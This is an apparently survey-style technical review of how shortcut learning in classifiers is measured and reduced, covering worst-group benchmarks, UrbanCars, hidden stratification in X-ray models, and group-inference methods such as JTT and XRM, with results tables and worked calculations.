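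Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the tests are at fault. On many of them, models with higher accuracy on the training domains also have higher accuracy on the new domain, a pattern known as *accuracy on the line*. If relying on shortcuts lowered accuracy on the new domain, the models that rely on them most should do better on the training domains and worse on the new one. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. The earlier *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives one such condition, which is that the non-causal correlation must reverse or become sufficiently weak outside the training data.

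An example shows why a small weakening isn't enough. Suppose one model correctly classifies 98% of birds on matching backgrounds and 70% on other backgrounds, while a second model gets 93% and 90%. The table gives each model's overall accuracy as the share of birds on matching backgrounds changes.

| Matching backgrounds | Model that relies on the background | Model that mostly doesn't |
|---|---|---|
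| 95% (training) | 96.6% | 92.9% |
| 85% | 93.8% | 92.6% |
| 80% | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| 50% | 84.0% | 91.5% |

A test set with 85% matching backgrounds differs from the training data, but the reliant model still scores higher on it overall. The order changes only when the share of matching backgrounds falls below 80%. Worst-group accuracy is 70% for the reliant model and 90% for the other whatever the mix, so group benchmarks avoid this problem for the attribute they name. The criticism applies to tests that report only overall accuracy in a new domain.

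ColoredMNIST can be set up either way. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes a version with three domains. In two of them, colour goes with the label 90% and 80% of the time, and in the third it points to the wrong label 90% of the time. Standard methods did well on the first two domains and poorly on the reversed one. Adding a fourth domain in which colour also usually pointed to the wrong label brought the worst result much closer to the typical one. The test had become easier without any change to the method, because the training data still included a domain with misleading colour when the reversed domain was held out.

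Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading datasets for domain generalisation and found that most still show accuracy on the line. The image datasets they checked came from DomainBed and WILDS, two widely used suites, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about the work. The article also reports their advice to prefer benchmarks without this pattern and to avoid averaging over datasets, which can hide the few that test for shortcuts. For new benchmarks, they recommend in the paper looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change a correlation from outside.

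*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy on the line can come from pooling different kinds of test examples. Its method, OODSelect, searches a test set for subsets on which models with higher accuracy on the training distribution do worse. It found such subsets in widely used benchmarks, and some contained more than half of the test set. So a dataset that looks useless as a whole may contain a good test of shortcuts. The search could also find some subsets by chance, so it matters that the examples in each have something recognisable in common, as the paper reports they do.

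A broken line, like a low worst-group score, has more than one possible explanation. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) traces failures of the pattern to noisy data combined with nuisance features, in both synthetic and real datasets. If so, mislabelled training examples may affect whether a benchmark appears to expose shortcuts. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* offers a different reason why special methods do well on Waterbirds and CelebA but may struggle on DomainBed. The spurious signals in Waterbirds and CelebA are simple and shift strongly, which suits methods that use groups, whereas those in DomainBed-style data can be subtle and spread over many features. If this explanation is right, ERM could match the other methods on DomainBed even if every model relied on shortcuts, because none of the methods could remove them.

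## What does the score miss when there are several attributes, or one nobody listed?

With two labels, *k* yes-or-no attributes make 2ᵏ⁺¹ groups, so one attribute makes 4 groups, two make 8 and five make 64. CelebA records 39 properties of each face besides blond hair. Combining all of them with the hair label would make about 1.1 trillion groups (2⁴⁰) for 162,770 training pictures, so almost every group would be empty.

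As groups are split by more attributes, the rare ones become too small first. CelebA has 1,387 blond men in its training set and 180 in its test set. If each added attribute split them evenly, four attributes, the number of distractors in Sagawa and colleagues' lipstick experiment, would make 16 subgroups with about 87 training pictures and 11 test pictures each. At a true accuracy of 90%, a score based on 11 pictures has a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. With seven added attributes, each subgroup would have about 11 training pictures and one or two test pictures.

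Real attributes rarely split a group evenly, which makes the problem worse. If 5% of the blond men share a trait, it appears in 69 training pictures and 9 test pictures. If a second, unrelated trait is equally rare, three or four training pictures show both, and the test set probably has none.

The gap between average and worst-group accuracy is also larger on benchmarks with more groups. Joshi and colleagues report results for eight methods other than ERM. Averaged over those methods, the gap is 3 points on CelebA and 7 on Waterbirds, which have four groups each. It is 13 points on two benchmarks with eight groups and 15 on SpuCoSun, which has sixteen (four kinds of scene, each with four kinds of added object). The number of groups may not be the cause, since these datasets differ in other ways. Part of the gap also comes from taking the minimum of several measurements, each with some sampling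 error. SpuCoSun has twelve rare groups with about 250 test pictures each. If all twelve had a true accuracy of 70%, the lowest measured accuracy would average about 65%.

### Two shortcuts in one picture

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built a dataset called UrbanCars to test two shortcuts at once. Each picture shows a car pasted onto a background, with another object to its right. The label is the type of car, "urban" (such as a sedan) or "country" (such as a truck). The background may be an alley or a forest road, and the object may be a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each match the car type 95% of the time, independently of each other.

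Both cues therefore match in 90.25% of the training pictures, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. There are 7,989 training pictures, so neither cue matches in about ten pictures of each type of car.

The table gives test accuracy when one or both cues don't match the car, calculated from the gaps Li and colleagues report. Each figure combines the two types of car. "Average" uses the training proportions, and "discarding" means cutting all groups to the same size.

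| Method | Attributes labelled for training | Average | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO | background | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO | object | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Group DRO | both | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Discarding | background | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
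| Discarding | object | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| Discarding | both | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |

The ERM model loses 15 points of accuracy when only the background is misleading, 11 when only the object is, and 69 when both are. When only one cue is misleading, the model can often still get the right answer from the other.

With labels for the background alone, group DRO gains 9.5 points of accuracy on pictures with misleading backgrounds but loses 17 on pictures with misleading objects. Discarding training pictures has a stronger effect in the same direction. The background then has almost no influence on the model's accuracy, which is about 56% with a misleading object whether or not the background is also misleading. Labels for both attributes avoid the trade-off, but discarding then leaves only about 80 training pictures, and average accuracy falls to 71%.

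A tester might list only the background and use test pictures in which the object still matches the car 95% of the time. On unusual backgrounds, this tester would measure 79.6% accuracy for ERM and 89.2% for group DRO trained with background labels. The four-group scores would not show that accuracy on misleading objects had fallen from 86% to 69%.

Scoring all eight groups doesn't fully solve the problem. Accuracy is lowest in the groups where both cues mislead, and there group DRO with background labels also beats ERM (39.5% against 28.4%). Li and colleagues therefore report three gaps instead of one minimum, for pictures with a misleading background, a misleading object, and both. Scoring each attribute separately would need fewer groups (20 overlapping ones for five attributes, instead of 64), but it would hide the worst combination. For example, on a balanced test set, the ERM model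 is right on about 55% of pictures with a misleading background and 57% of those with a misleading object, about twice its accuracy when both mislead.

Several methods that use no attribute labels, including some that guess the groups from a first model's mistakes, also reduced reliance on one cue but increased it on the other. Li and colleagues avoided this with an ensemble of last layers, each trained on pictures edited in a different way. The ensemble's accuracy was 94.6% when the background was misleading, 94.0% when the object was misleading and 90.8% when both were. The method doesn't need attribute labels for individual pictures, but its developers must know which cues to edit.

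Later studies report better results on UrbanCars when both attributes are known. In the table by Li and colleagues, DFR (last-layer retraining) correctly classified 44.5% of the pictures in which both cues mislead. Joshi and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 81.9% for DFR after extensive tuning, and a 2026 comparison reports 86.9%. The low 2022 scores therefore partly reflected how researchers trained the models. The trade-off between attributes matters most when developers have labelled only some of them.

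### Why removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show the mechanism in a linear model small enough to work out by hand. The inputs are three numbers, *z*₁, *z*₂ and *z*₃, and the correct answer is *y* = 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂ + 2*z*₃. There are also two spurious features:

*s*₁ = *z*₁ − 3*z*₂ and *s*₂ = *z*₁ − 3*z*₃

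The only training example is *z* = (1, 0, 0), for which *s*₁ = 1, *s*₂ = 1 and *y* = 2. Many combinations of weights fit it. Khani and Liang study the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, because gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends to find it in models like this.

In the training example, *z*₁, *s*₁ and *s*₂ all equal 1, so their weights must add up to 2. Equal weights of 2/3 give the smallest sum of squares. If the developers remove *s*₂, the two remaining weights must still add up to 2, so each becomes 1, and the weight on *s*₁ grows by half.

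Some test examples get worse predictions as a result. For *z* = (0, 1, 0), the correct answer is 2 and *s*₁ is −3. The model with both spurious features predicts −2, and the model without *s*₂ predicts −3. For *z* = (0, 0, 1), where *s*₂ is the misleading feature, removing it improves the prediction from −2 to 0.

For two spurious features, the general rule is

*w*₁ = (*t*₁ − *w*₂*c*₁₂) / (1 + *c*₁₁)

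Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights on the two features. The other terms measure overlap in the training data: *t*₁ between *s*₁ and the answer, *c*₁₂ between the two spurious features, and *c*₁₁ between *s*₁ and itself. In the example, *t*₁ is 2, and *c*₁₂ and *c*₁₁ are both 1. Removing *s*₂ sets *w*₂ to zero, so *w*₁ rises if *w*₂ and *c*₁₂ were both positive. If *w*₂ was positive but *c*₁₂ was negative, *w*₁ falls, so a trade-off isn't inevitable.

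Khani and Liang also tested this on CelebA, with lipstick as the label. Removing hair colour as an input lowered accuracy on people with earrings but no lipstick from 37.0% to 33.3%. The drop fits the theory but is small, and the paper's descriptions of the test are inconsistent about whether the remaining spurious feature was earrings or a necklace.

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) worked out which groups do worse when developers remove a shortcut from a simplified classifier. The classifier's features are independent given the label. Each feature adds its log odds of agreeing with the label to a total if it points to the right answer, and subtracts them if it points to the wrong one. The prediction is right when the total is positive.

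Suppose the bird's shape agrees with the label 90% of the time in training, the background 95% and a watermark 80%. Their contributions are about 2.2, 2.9 and 1.4. A bird on a misleading background with a helpful watermark has a total of about 0.6, so the prediction is right. If the developers randomise the watermark in training, the total drops to −0.7 and the prediction is wrong. The total for birds with a misleading background and a misleading watermark rises from −2.1 to −0.7, but those predictions are still wrong. Worst-group accuracy therefore stays at 0%, even though accuracy for the group with the misleading background and helpful watermark has fallen from 100% to 0%.

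Randomising the background instead would leave 2.2 − 1.4 = 0.8 in the worst case, and every group would be classified correctly. In this model, developers need to remove only enough shortcuts for the real feature to outweigh the remaining shortcuts combined. Removing more never lowers worst-group accuracy, but it can lower accuracy on other groups.

Alavi used AI assistants to help formulate and prove these claims, then tested them on real networks. In a version of Waterbirds with a watermark that matched the label 90% of the time, ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 66.5%. Randomising the background raised it to 93.4%, but accuracy on pictures where only the watermark misled fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. In a test on pictures of cats and dogs with eight artificial shortcuts, randomising four of the shortcuts reduced accuracy by 42 points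 on groups where only the other four misled.

### A watermark in ImageNet

ImageNet has no list of spurious attributes, and researchers had used it for years before Li and colleagues noticed one in its "carton" category. Many of the training pictures have a watermark of Chinese characters across the centre, with the names of carton factories or their contacts. None of the carton pictures in the validation set has one. A ResNet-50 recognised 48% of the validation cartons, compared with 76% accuracy over all categories.

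To test whether the watermark mattered, Li and colleagues added a similar one to every validation picture and called the result ImageNet-W. The ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Across all the models they tested, including some trained on far more pictures, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points and accuracy on cartons rose by an average of 26.7. No division of the original validation cartons into groups could have revealed this, because none of them had the watermark.

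The evidence for a trade-off is weaker here than on UrbanCars. Training on pictures with altered textures made a network less dependent on texture, but raised the watermark's benefit for cartons from 30 to 36 points. That increase amounts to three pictures, since each category has 50 validation pictures. The loss in overall accuracy from the watermark barely changed, from 25.4 points to 25.9.

### How much a high score guarantees

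A group's accuracy is itself an average over every attribute that nobody listed. Suppose a model has an accuracy of *s* on a listed group, and an unlisted trait occurs in a share *r* of that group's test examples. In the worst case, all the model's errors fall on the examples with the trait. Their accuracy is then

1 − (1 − *s*) / *r*

or zero if this number is negative. With 90% accuracy on the group, a trait that half the examples share guarantees at least 80% on those examples. For a trait in one example out of five, the guarantee is 50%, and for one in ten or fewer there is none.

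Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO model misclassified 20 blond men in CelebA. If 20 or fewer of the blond men share a trait, the model could have misclassified every man who has it. In a test by Jo and colleagues, group DRO lost 30 points when the blond men wore glasses, which shows that an unlisted trait can have an effect this large in practice.

The guarantee for any mix of the listed groups therefore holds only if each group's mix of unlisted attributes stays the same. A high score doesn't support the broader claim that the model avoids shortcuts, or even that it avoids the same shortcut on inputs the test left out.

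### Finding attributes that nobody listed

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) use the term *hidden stratification* for unrecognised subsets within a label. "Lung cancer", for example, covers tumours that look quite different. They tried three ways of finding such subsets.

One method is to list the subsets in advance and label which test examples belong to each. A radiologist did this for hip fractures, and the model detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. That weakness doesn't necessarily involve a spurious attribute. The method gives clear results for the listed subsets but can't find one that the list's author didn't think of.

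Another way to find an unlisted attribute is to inspect the model's mistakes. A radiologist reviewing a chest X-ray model's errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without the chest drain used to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled whether each collapsed lung in the test set had a drain. The model's *AUC*, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than one without it, was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Since 80% of the cases had a drain, the overall AUC mostly reflected patients who were already being treated, even though an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal. Finding this problem required someone who could recognise a drain and knew what it meant.

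The third way is to let an algorithm search for subsets. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped test images by the similarity of the model's internal features, then compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Among X-rays of collapsed lungs, 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error cluster showed drains, so a person comparing the clusters would probably notice the difference. On X-rays of bones and joints, the two clusters contained similar proportions of the subsets the researchers already knew about.

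Clustering can fail because a network's features may omit the attribute that matters. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant variation, which makes it hard to find in their features. Dividing the data by recorded attributes also misses variation that clinical records don't mention, such as subtle differences in how a machine took the picture. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that clinically relevant failures don't always match the information most readily available to developers.

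*Domino* (2022) automates more of the search for *slices*, subsets whose examples have something in common and on which a model does badly. It represents examples in a space shared by pictures and text, and groups them by their content and the model's errors. It then uses the shared space to suggest a description of each slice in words. It needs only the model's outputs, so users can apply it to a model whose internals they can't see. The paper left open whether people can act on the descriptions, and how to find slices on which the model is only slightly worse.

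*Spurious Features Everywhere* searched all 1,000 ImageNet categories for features that can trigger a prediction on their own. For each category, the researchers split the network's score into components that vary among the training pictures. They then changed the pixels of a plain grey image to make one component as strong as possible. They used a network trained to resist small deliberate distortions, because other networks would produce meaningless noise at this step. From the 128 components with the most variation, they kept the ten whose generated images the network assigned to the category most confidently.

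A machine learning researcher then looked at each component's generated image, the five training pictures that activated it most, and heat maps of the important regions. The researcher marked a component as spurious if all three pointed to something outside the category's object, such as a bird feeder for "hummingbird". This took about 45 seconds per category, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 features in 233 categories remained. The feeder was fully visible in only 15% of the hummingbird training pictures, so a feature doesn't have to be common to be harmful. But the search can miss features outside the ten selected components, and it depends on the reviewers' view of what belongs to each object.

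Newer systems can suggest attributes without a person inspecting every category. Alavi's method compares pictures that a model gets wrong, or nearly wrong, with those it classifies most confidently. AI models describe both sets and turn the differences into hypotheses. The method then edits pictures to test whether the suspected attribute affects the model's answer. It identified the two shortcuts in UrbanCars, and gender in CelebA, from the model's mistakes alone.

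Fixing the problem was harder. Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from ERM's 20.0% to 94.1% with the benchmark's own tools for swapping backgrounds and objects, and to 72.0% with edits made by an image generator. On CelebA, generated edits gave 42.8%, slightly below ERM's 44.8%.

A model's answers also change when an edit replaces the object it is supposed to recognise. In the Waterbirds test with a watermark, Alavi included an edit that swapped a waterbird for a landbird, or the reverse, but kept the old label. The sensitivity test flagged this edit along with the background and the watermark. A separate check rejected the edit because the label was no longer correct. Without that check, worst-group accuracy fell from 98.2% to 85.6%, because the model had trained on pictures of landbirds labelled as waterbirds.

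## Can groups be inferred from a biased model's errors?

An ERM model fails far more often on waterbirds in forests than on waterbirds at sea, so its mistakes give some information about the background even when nobody has recorded it. Several training methods use this information without needing anyone to interpret the mistakes. They train a *biased reference model*, which is meant to learn the easy correlation and little else, and use its behaviour to guess which training examples belong to the minority groups. They then train a final model with more weight on those examples.

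### Just Train Twice

The simplest of these methods is Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu and colleagues presented in 2021. It has four steps:

1. Train a reference model by ERM for a limited number of passes, *T*, through the training data.
2. Collect the training examples that this model gets wrong. These are the *error set*.
3. Build a new training set that contains every example in the error set λ times and every other example once.
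4. Train the final model on it by ERM.

*T* must be limited because a large network that trains for long enough classifies every training example correctly, which leaves the error set empty. On Waterbirds, JTT worked well when *T* was between 40 and 60 passes and worse outside that range.

The table gives worst-group test accuracy. CVaR DRO, which minimises the average loss over the worst fraction of examples, also trains without group labels.

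| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO (with group labels) | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

JTT improves worst-group accuracy over ERM by an average of 16.2 points across four datasets and closes an average of 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. The share of the gap closed ranges from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments, but Liu and colleagues report that simply balancing the labels does about as well as group DRO on CivilComments, so JTT closes the most of the gap on the dataset where a simpler method was available. JTT's average accuracy is a mean of 4.2 points below that of the best method on each dataset, with the largest loss (7.6 points) on CelebA.

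### What the error set contains

Liu and colleagues used the group annotations afterwards to check which examples JTT had picked out. They report how much more common each group is in the error set than in the training data. Based on these figures and the group sizes, the Waterbirds error set contained about 257 pictures, made up roughly as follows.

| Group | Training pictures | Pictures in the error set | Share of the group |
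|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 88% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 69 | 37% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 13% |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 0.1% |

The reference model's error set includes nearly all the waterbirds on land, but more than half of it consists of waterbirds on water, where the correlation holds. It also leaves out most of the landbirds on water. On CelebA, the error set has about 14,000 photographs, of which roughly three quarters show blond women and only 9% show blond men. In both datasets the error set consists largely of examples with the rarer label, and Liu and colleagues suggest label imbalance as the reason.

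When Liu and colleagues removed these unintended members, the waterbirds on water, from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they replaced every picture in the set with a random one from the same group, it fell only to 86.0%. So JTT's success on Waterbirds depends on the mix of groups in the error set rather than the particular pictures, and comes partly from correcting the label imbalance.

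Keeping the error set fixed also matters. CVaR DRO keeps recomputing which examples have the highest loss, and the waterbirds on land move in and out of its selection during training. Liu and colleagues tried a version of JTT that updated the error set from the final model's mistakes. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% with an update every 50 passes and 77.1% with one every 10. They left the theoretical explanation for this as an open question.

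### Other ways to use a biased model

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, trained the two networks side by side and made one of them biased on purpose. If *p* is the probability that the biased network gives to the correct label, its loss on the example is

(1 − *p*^*q*) / *q*

where *q* is a constant between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the gradient of the usual loss multiplied by *p*^*q*, so the network learns mostly from examples it already finds easy. With *q* = 0.7, the multiplier is 0.93 for an example at *p* = 0.9 and 0.20 for one at *p* = 0.1.

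The other network trains on the usual loss, with each example weighted by the biased network's loss divided by the sum of both networks' losses. If the biased network gives the correct label a probability of 10% and the other network gives it 60%, the losses are 2.30 and 0.51, and the weight is 0.82. If the biased network instead gives the correct label 95%, the weight drops to 0.09. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, this method reached 78.0% on Waterbirds and 77.2% on CelebA, below JTT on both.

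Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (EIIL), look for the division of the training data that makes a trained reference model look most inconsistent, rather than counting its mistakes. For any division, they measure how strongly the loss in each part would respond to scaling the model's outputs up or down slightly. A model that relies on backgrounds, for example, would do better with more confidence on pictures with matching backgrounds and with less confidence on the others. Separating the two kinds of picture therefore gives a strong response, and an algorithm adjusts each example's assignment to make the response as strong as possible. The final model then has to work well in both parts, called *environments*.

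Sohoni and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, trained an ERM model, clustered the examples of each label by the model's internal features, and ran group DRO with the clusters as groups. For each subclass on which the ERM model did poorly, one cluster contained a large share of that subclass's examples, in a higher concentration than chance would give. On a set of skin-lesion photographs, the method often split the lesions without a patch into several clusters. Sohoni and colleagues found that these lesions were of two distinct kinds, which the annotations had merged.

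The methods that depend on a reference model's mistakes share a weakness, which is that a network can memorise a minority example and stop getting it wrong. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, avoid this by judging every example with a network that never trained on it. Their method trains twin networks:

1. Each twin trains on a random half of the training data.
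2. During training, each twin also predicts the labels of the other half. If it confidently contradicts a label, the algorithm probably replaces that label with the prediction, and the other twin then trains on the replacement. With two labels, the probability is 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the confidence. It is 0 at a confidence of 50% and 80% at a confidence of 90%.
3. After training, an example goes into the "mistake" environment if either twin gets its original label wrong. Combining the two environments with the labels gives the groups.

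Replacing labels makes the twins worse classifiers, as intended. Ordinary ERM twins would get about half of the minority examples right, so the inferred groups would be mixed. When the twins train on each other's confident mistakes, they rely more and more on the shortcut. Pezeshki and colleagues choose the settings that replace the most labels, so they don't need group annotations until the final test.

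The table gives worst-group accuracy for group DRO with three kinds of groups, always scored on the human annotations.

| Groups used in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 67.3% | 68.4% | 68.6% | 66.6% | 9.9% |
| Human annotations | 86.5% | 88.3% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 10.1% |
| Inferred by XRM | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 72.2% | 69.7% |

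With group DRO, the inferred groups are about as useful as the annotated ones, except on the coloured digits, where they are far more useful. The two differed widely when Pezeshki and colleagues instead discarded examples until all groups were the same size. On CivilComments, the inferred groups gave 44.6% and the annotated groups 71.1%. On MultiNLI, the inferred groups did better, with 72.0% against 52.4%.

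### Spurious as whatever a network learns first

These methods don't test whether an attribute causes the label or whether the task permits its use. In effect, they define an attribute as spurious if a particular network, with a given training time and settings, uses it to predict the label before learning anything better. A different attribute may qualify if the network or training time changes.

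Pezeshki and colleagues regard this dependence on the network as an advantage, because different networks learn different misleading patterns, some of which people can't see, and annotations help only if they match what the network has learned. The coloured-digits experiment supports their view, since group DRO failed with the human-made groups and worked with the inferred ones. But the definition fails when the reference model's mistakes are caused by something other than the shortcut, when the model learns the shortcut too slowly, or when the feature it learns quickly is the right one.

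**Mislabelled and hard examples.** Suppose 5% of the Waterbirds training labels are flipped at random, and the reference model predicts from the background alone. About 228 of the 4,555 pictures with matching backgrounds then have labels that contradict the background, so they enter the error set. The error set also contains about 228 of the 240 genuine minority pictures, because the other 12 have flipped labels that agree with the background. Half of the error set is therefore mislabelled, and JTT repeats those pictures as often as the correctly labelled ones.

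A biased model can't easily tell minority examples from mislabelled ones. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) notes that the loss Nam, Cha and colleagues use to make a network biased was originally a remedy for wrong labels. It lets a network fit the clean examples and delays memorising the mislabelled ones. Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, make the same connection and note that minority examples can look like mislabelled data to such a network. XRM's rule for choosing settings has a similar problem, because wrong labels also lead to many confident predictions that contradict the labels.

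Many examples in MultiNLI are difficult for reasons other than the named attribute. The figures of Liu and colleagues imply that the error set contains about 61,000 sentence pairs (30% of the training data). Only 2.2% of these pairs come from the worst group, neutral pairs with a negation word, and about 96% contain none of the four negation words. JTT therefore mostly repeats hard pairs unrelated to the named attribute, which may explain why it closes less than half of the gap to group DRO on this dataset.

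Joshi and colleagues tested the effect of a slowly learned shortcut with two versions of SpuCoSun, their dataset of four kinds of scene with added objects. In the fast version, each kind of scene usually comes with one type of object, such as a golf ball in recreational scenes. In the slow version, the object varies (a golf ball, basketball or tennis ball), so a network takes longer to learn the connection, although it still learns the objects before the scenes. The pictures are otherwise identical. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

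| Method | Fast shortcut | Slow shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| JTT | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE (clusters the outputs of an early model) | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| EIIL | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| Balanced sampling with group labels | 64.4% | 69.9% |

The slow shortcut harms ERM less, and a method that knows the groups handles it better, but JTT loses almost 8 points and SPARE loses 4. Joshi and colleagues explain that a network that can't learn the objects quickly relies partly on the scene even early in training. It then classifies some minority pictures correctly, and the methods assign those pictures to the majority. EIIL didn't lose accuracy, so not every method that infers groups has this weakness. With about 250 test pictures per group, sampling error has a standard deviation of about 3 points, so of the three methods, only JTT shows a convincing loss.

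Testing on Waterbirds and CelebA can't reveal this problem because networks learn the spurious attributes in both datasets very early. Good results on them are therefore weak evidence that a method would find a less obvious shortcut.

A network can learn a feature quickly even when that feature is the intended one. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* describes networks trained on X-rays from several sources, where the source correlated with pneumonia. When trained to detect pneumonia, a network quickly learned the source instead. When trained to identify the source, a network showed almost no sign of learning about pneumonia. The source is the easier feature in both tasks, but it is a shortcut only when the task is to detect pneumonia. The order of learning therefore can't show which of two features is the intended one, just as the counts can't when someone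 swaps the roles of bird and background.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (*ZIN*, 2022) ran an experiment in which such a mistake has severe consequences. In the usual set of coloured digits, shape has a stable connection with the label, and colour is a stronger but unreliable cue. They built a second set in which colour has the stable connection and shape is unreliable. The table gives accuracy on test data in which the unreliable cue points to the wrong label 90% of the time.

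| Method | Shape is reliable | Colour is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant training with the true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL improves on the ERM model when colour is the shortcut, but does much worse when colour is the feature the model should use. In both cases, EIIL treats colour as spurious and trains the final model to use shape, so a developer who saw only the training data would have no warning that the second model was worse.

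A safeguard requires a judgement about the task. Alavi's method, for example, separately checks that an edited picture still fits its label. JTT, EIIL and XRM have no equivalent step.

### Two worlds with the same data

Lin and colleagues proved that no algorithm can remove the problem. Their example has two possible worlds, each with two environments of equal size. The percentages show how often each feature agrees with the label.

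| | Shape | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| World A, environment 1 | 75% | 80% |
| World A, environment 2 | 75% | 90% |
| World B, environment 1 | 80% | 85% |
| World B, environment 2 | 70% | 85% |
| Either world, environments mixed together | 75% | 85% |

In world A, the label depends on shape, and colour is spurious because its agreement with the label changes between environments. In world B, the roles are reversed. Once the environments are mixed, the two worlds produce identical data. Both features agree with the label in 63.75% of examples, only colour does in 21.25%, only shape does in 11.25%, and neither does in 3.75%.

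An algorithm that receives only inputs and labels must choose the same feature in both worlds, so its choice is wrong in at least one. More data doesn't help, because the two distributions are identical. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that for any data that arise from a mixture of environments in this way, another process generates the same data but has different stable features.

The theorem implies that the success of JTT and XRM depends on the network learning the spurious feature first, which the inputs and labels can't confirm. The methods can still work on a given dataset, and Waterbirds and CelebA satisfy the assumption well enough. But researchers chose these benchmarks partly because ERM models fail on them, so they are a favourable sample of the problems a developer might meet.

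Additional information can distinguish the two worlds. Suppose every digit has a date, and the two environments come from different years. In world A, colour's agreement with the label rises from 80% to 90% while shape's stays at 75%. In world B, colour's agreement stays at 85% and shape's changes. Lin and colleagues use such a variable, which could also be a location or other recorded information, to divide the data. Their method looks for a division in which classifiers fitted separately to each part do much better than one shared classifier, and penalises the model for features that cause this difference. They derive conditions on the extra variable that are necessary and sufficient in a fairly general setting. A random number attached to each example would be useless, because every division based on it would show the same 75% agreement for shape and 85% for colour.

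### How group labels come back

In JTT, the additional information comes from the validation set. Liu and colleagues chose the hyperparameters *T*, λ and regularisation strength by worst-group accuracy on group-annotated validation data. They then repeated the choice using average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels. The table gives worst-group test accuracy under both rules.

| Method | Waterbirds, chosen by average | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst group |
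|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Without the annotations, JTT loses 24 points on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA. The validation labels determine how long the reference model trains, and therefore which feature counts as the one it learned first. A developer who annotated a different attribute could get a different *T* and a different error set. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the user still has to know about the spurious correlation and define groups accordingly.

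The number of labels can be small. JTT reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with a tenth of the validation set, or 119 pictures, but only 76.0% with a twentieth. On CelebA it reached 82.2% with 993 photographs, about nine of which would show blond men. However, each combination of settings requires training a reference model, inferring groups and training a final model, and Joshi and colleagues estimate that finding good settings therefore takes about 100 times as much computation as for other methods. They propose checking the inferred groups against the annotated validation data, because the accuracy of the groups predicted the final score well.

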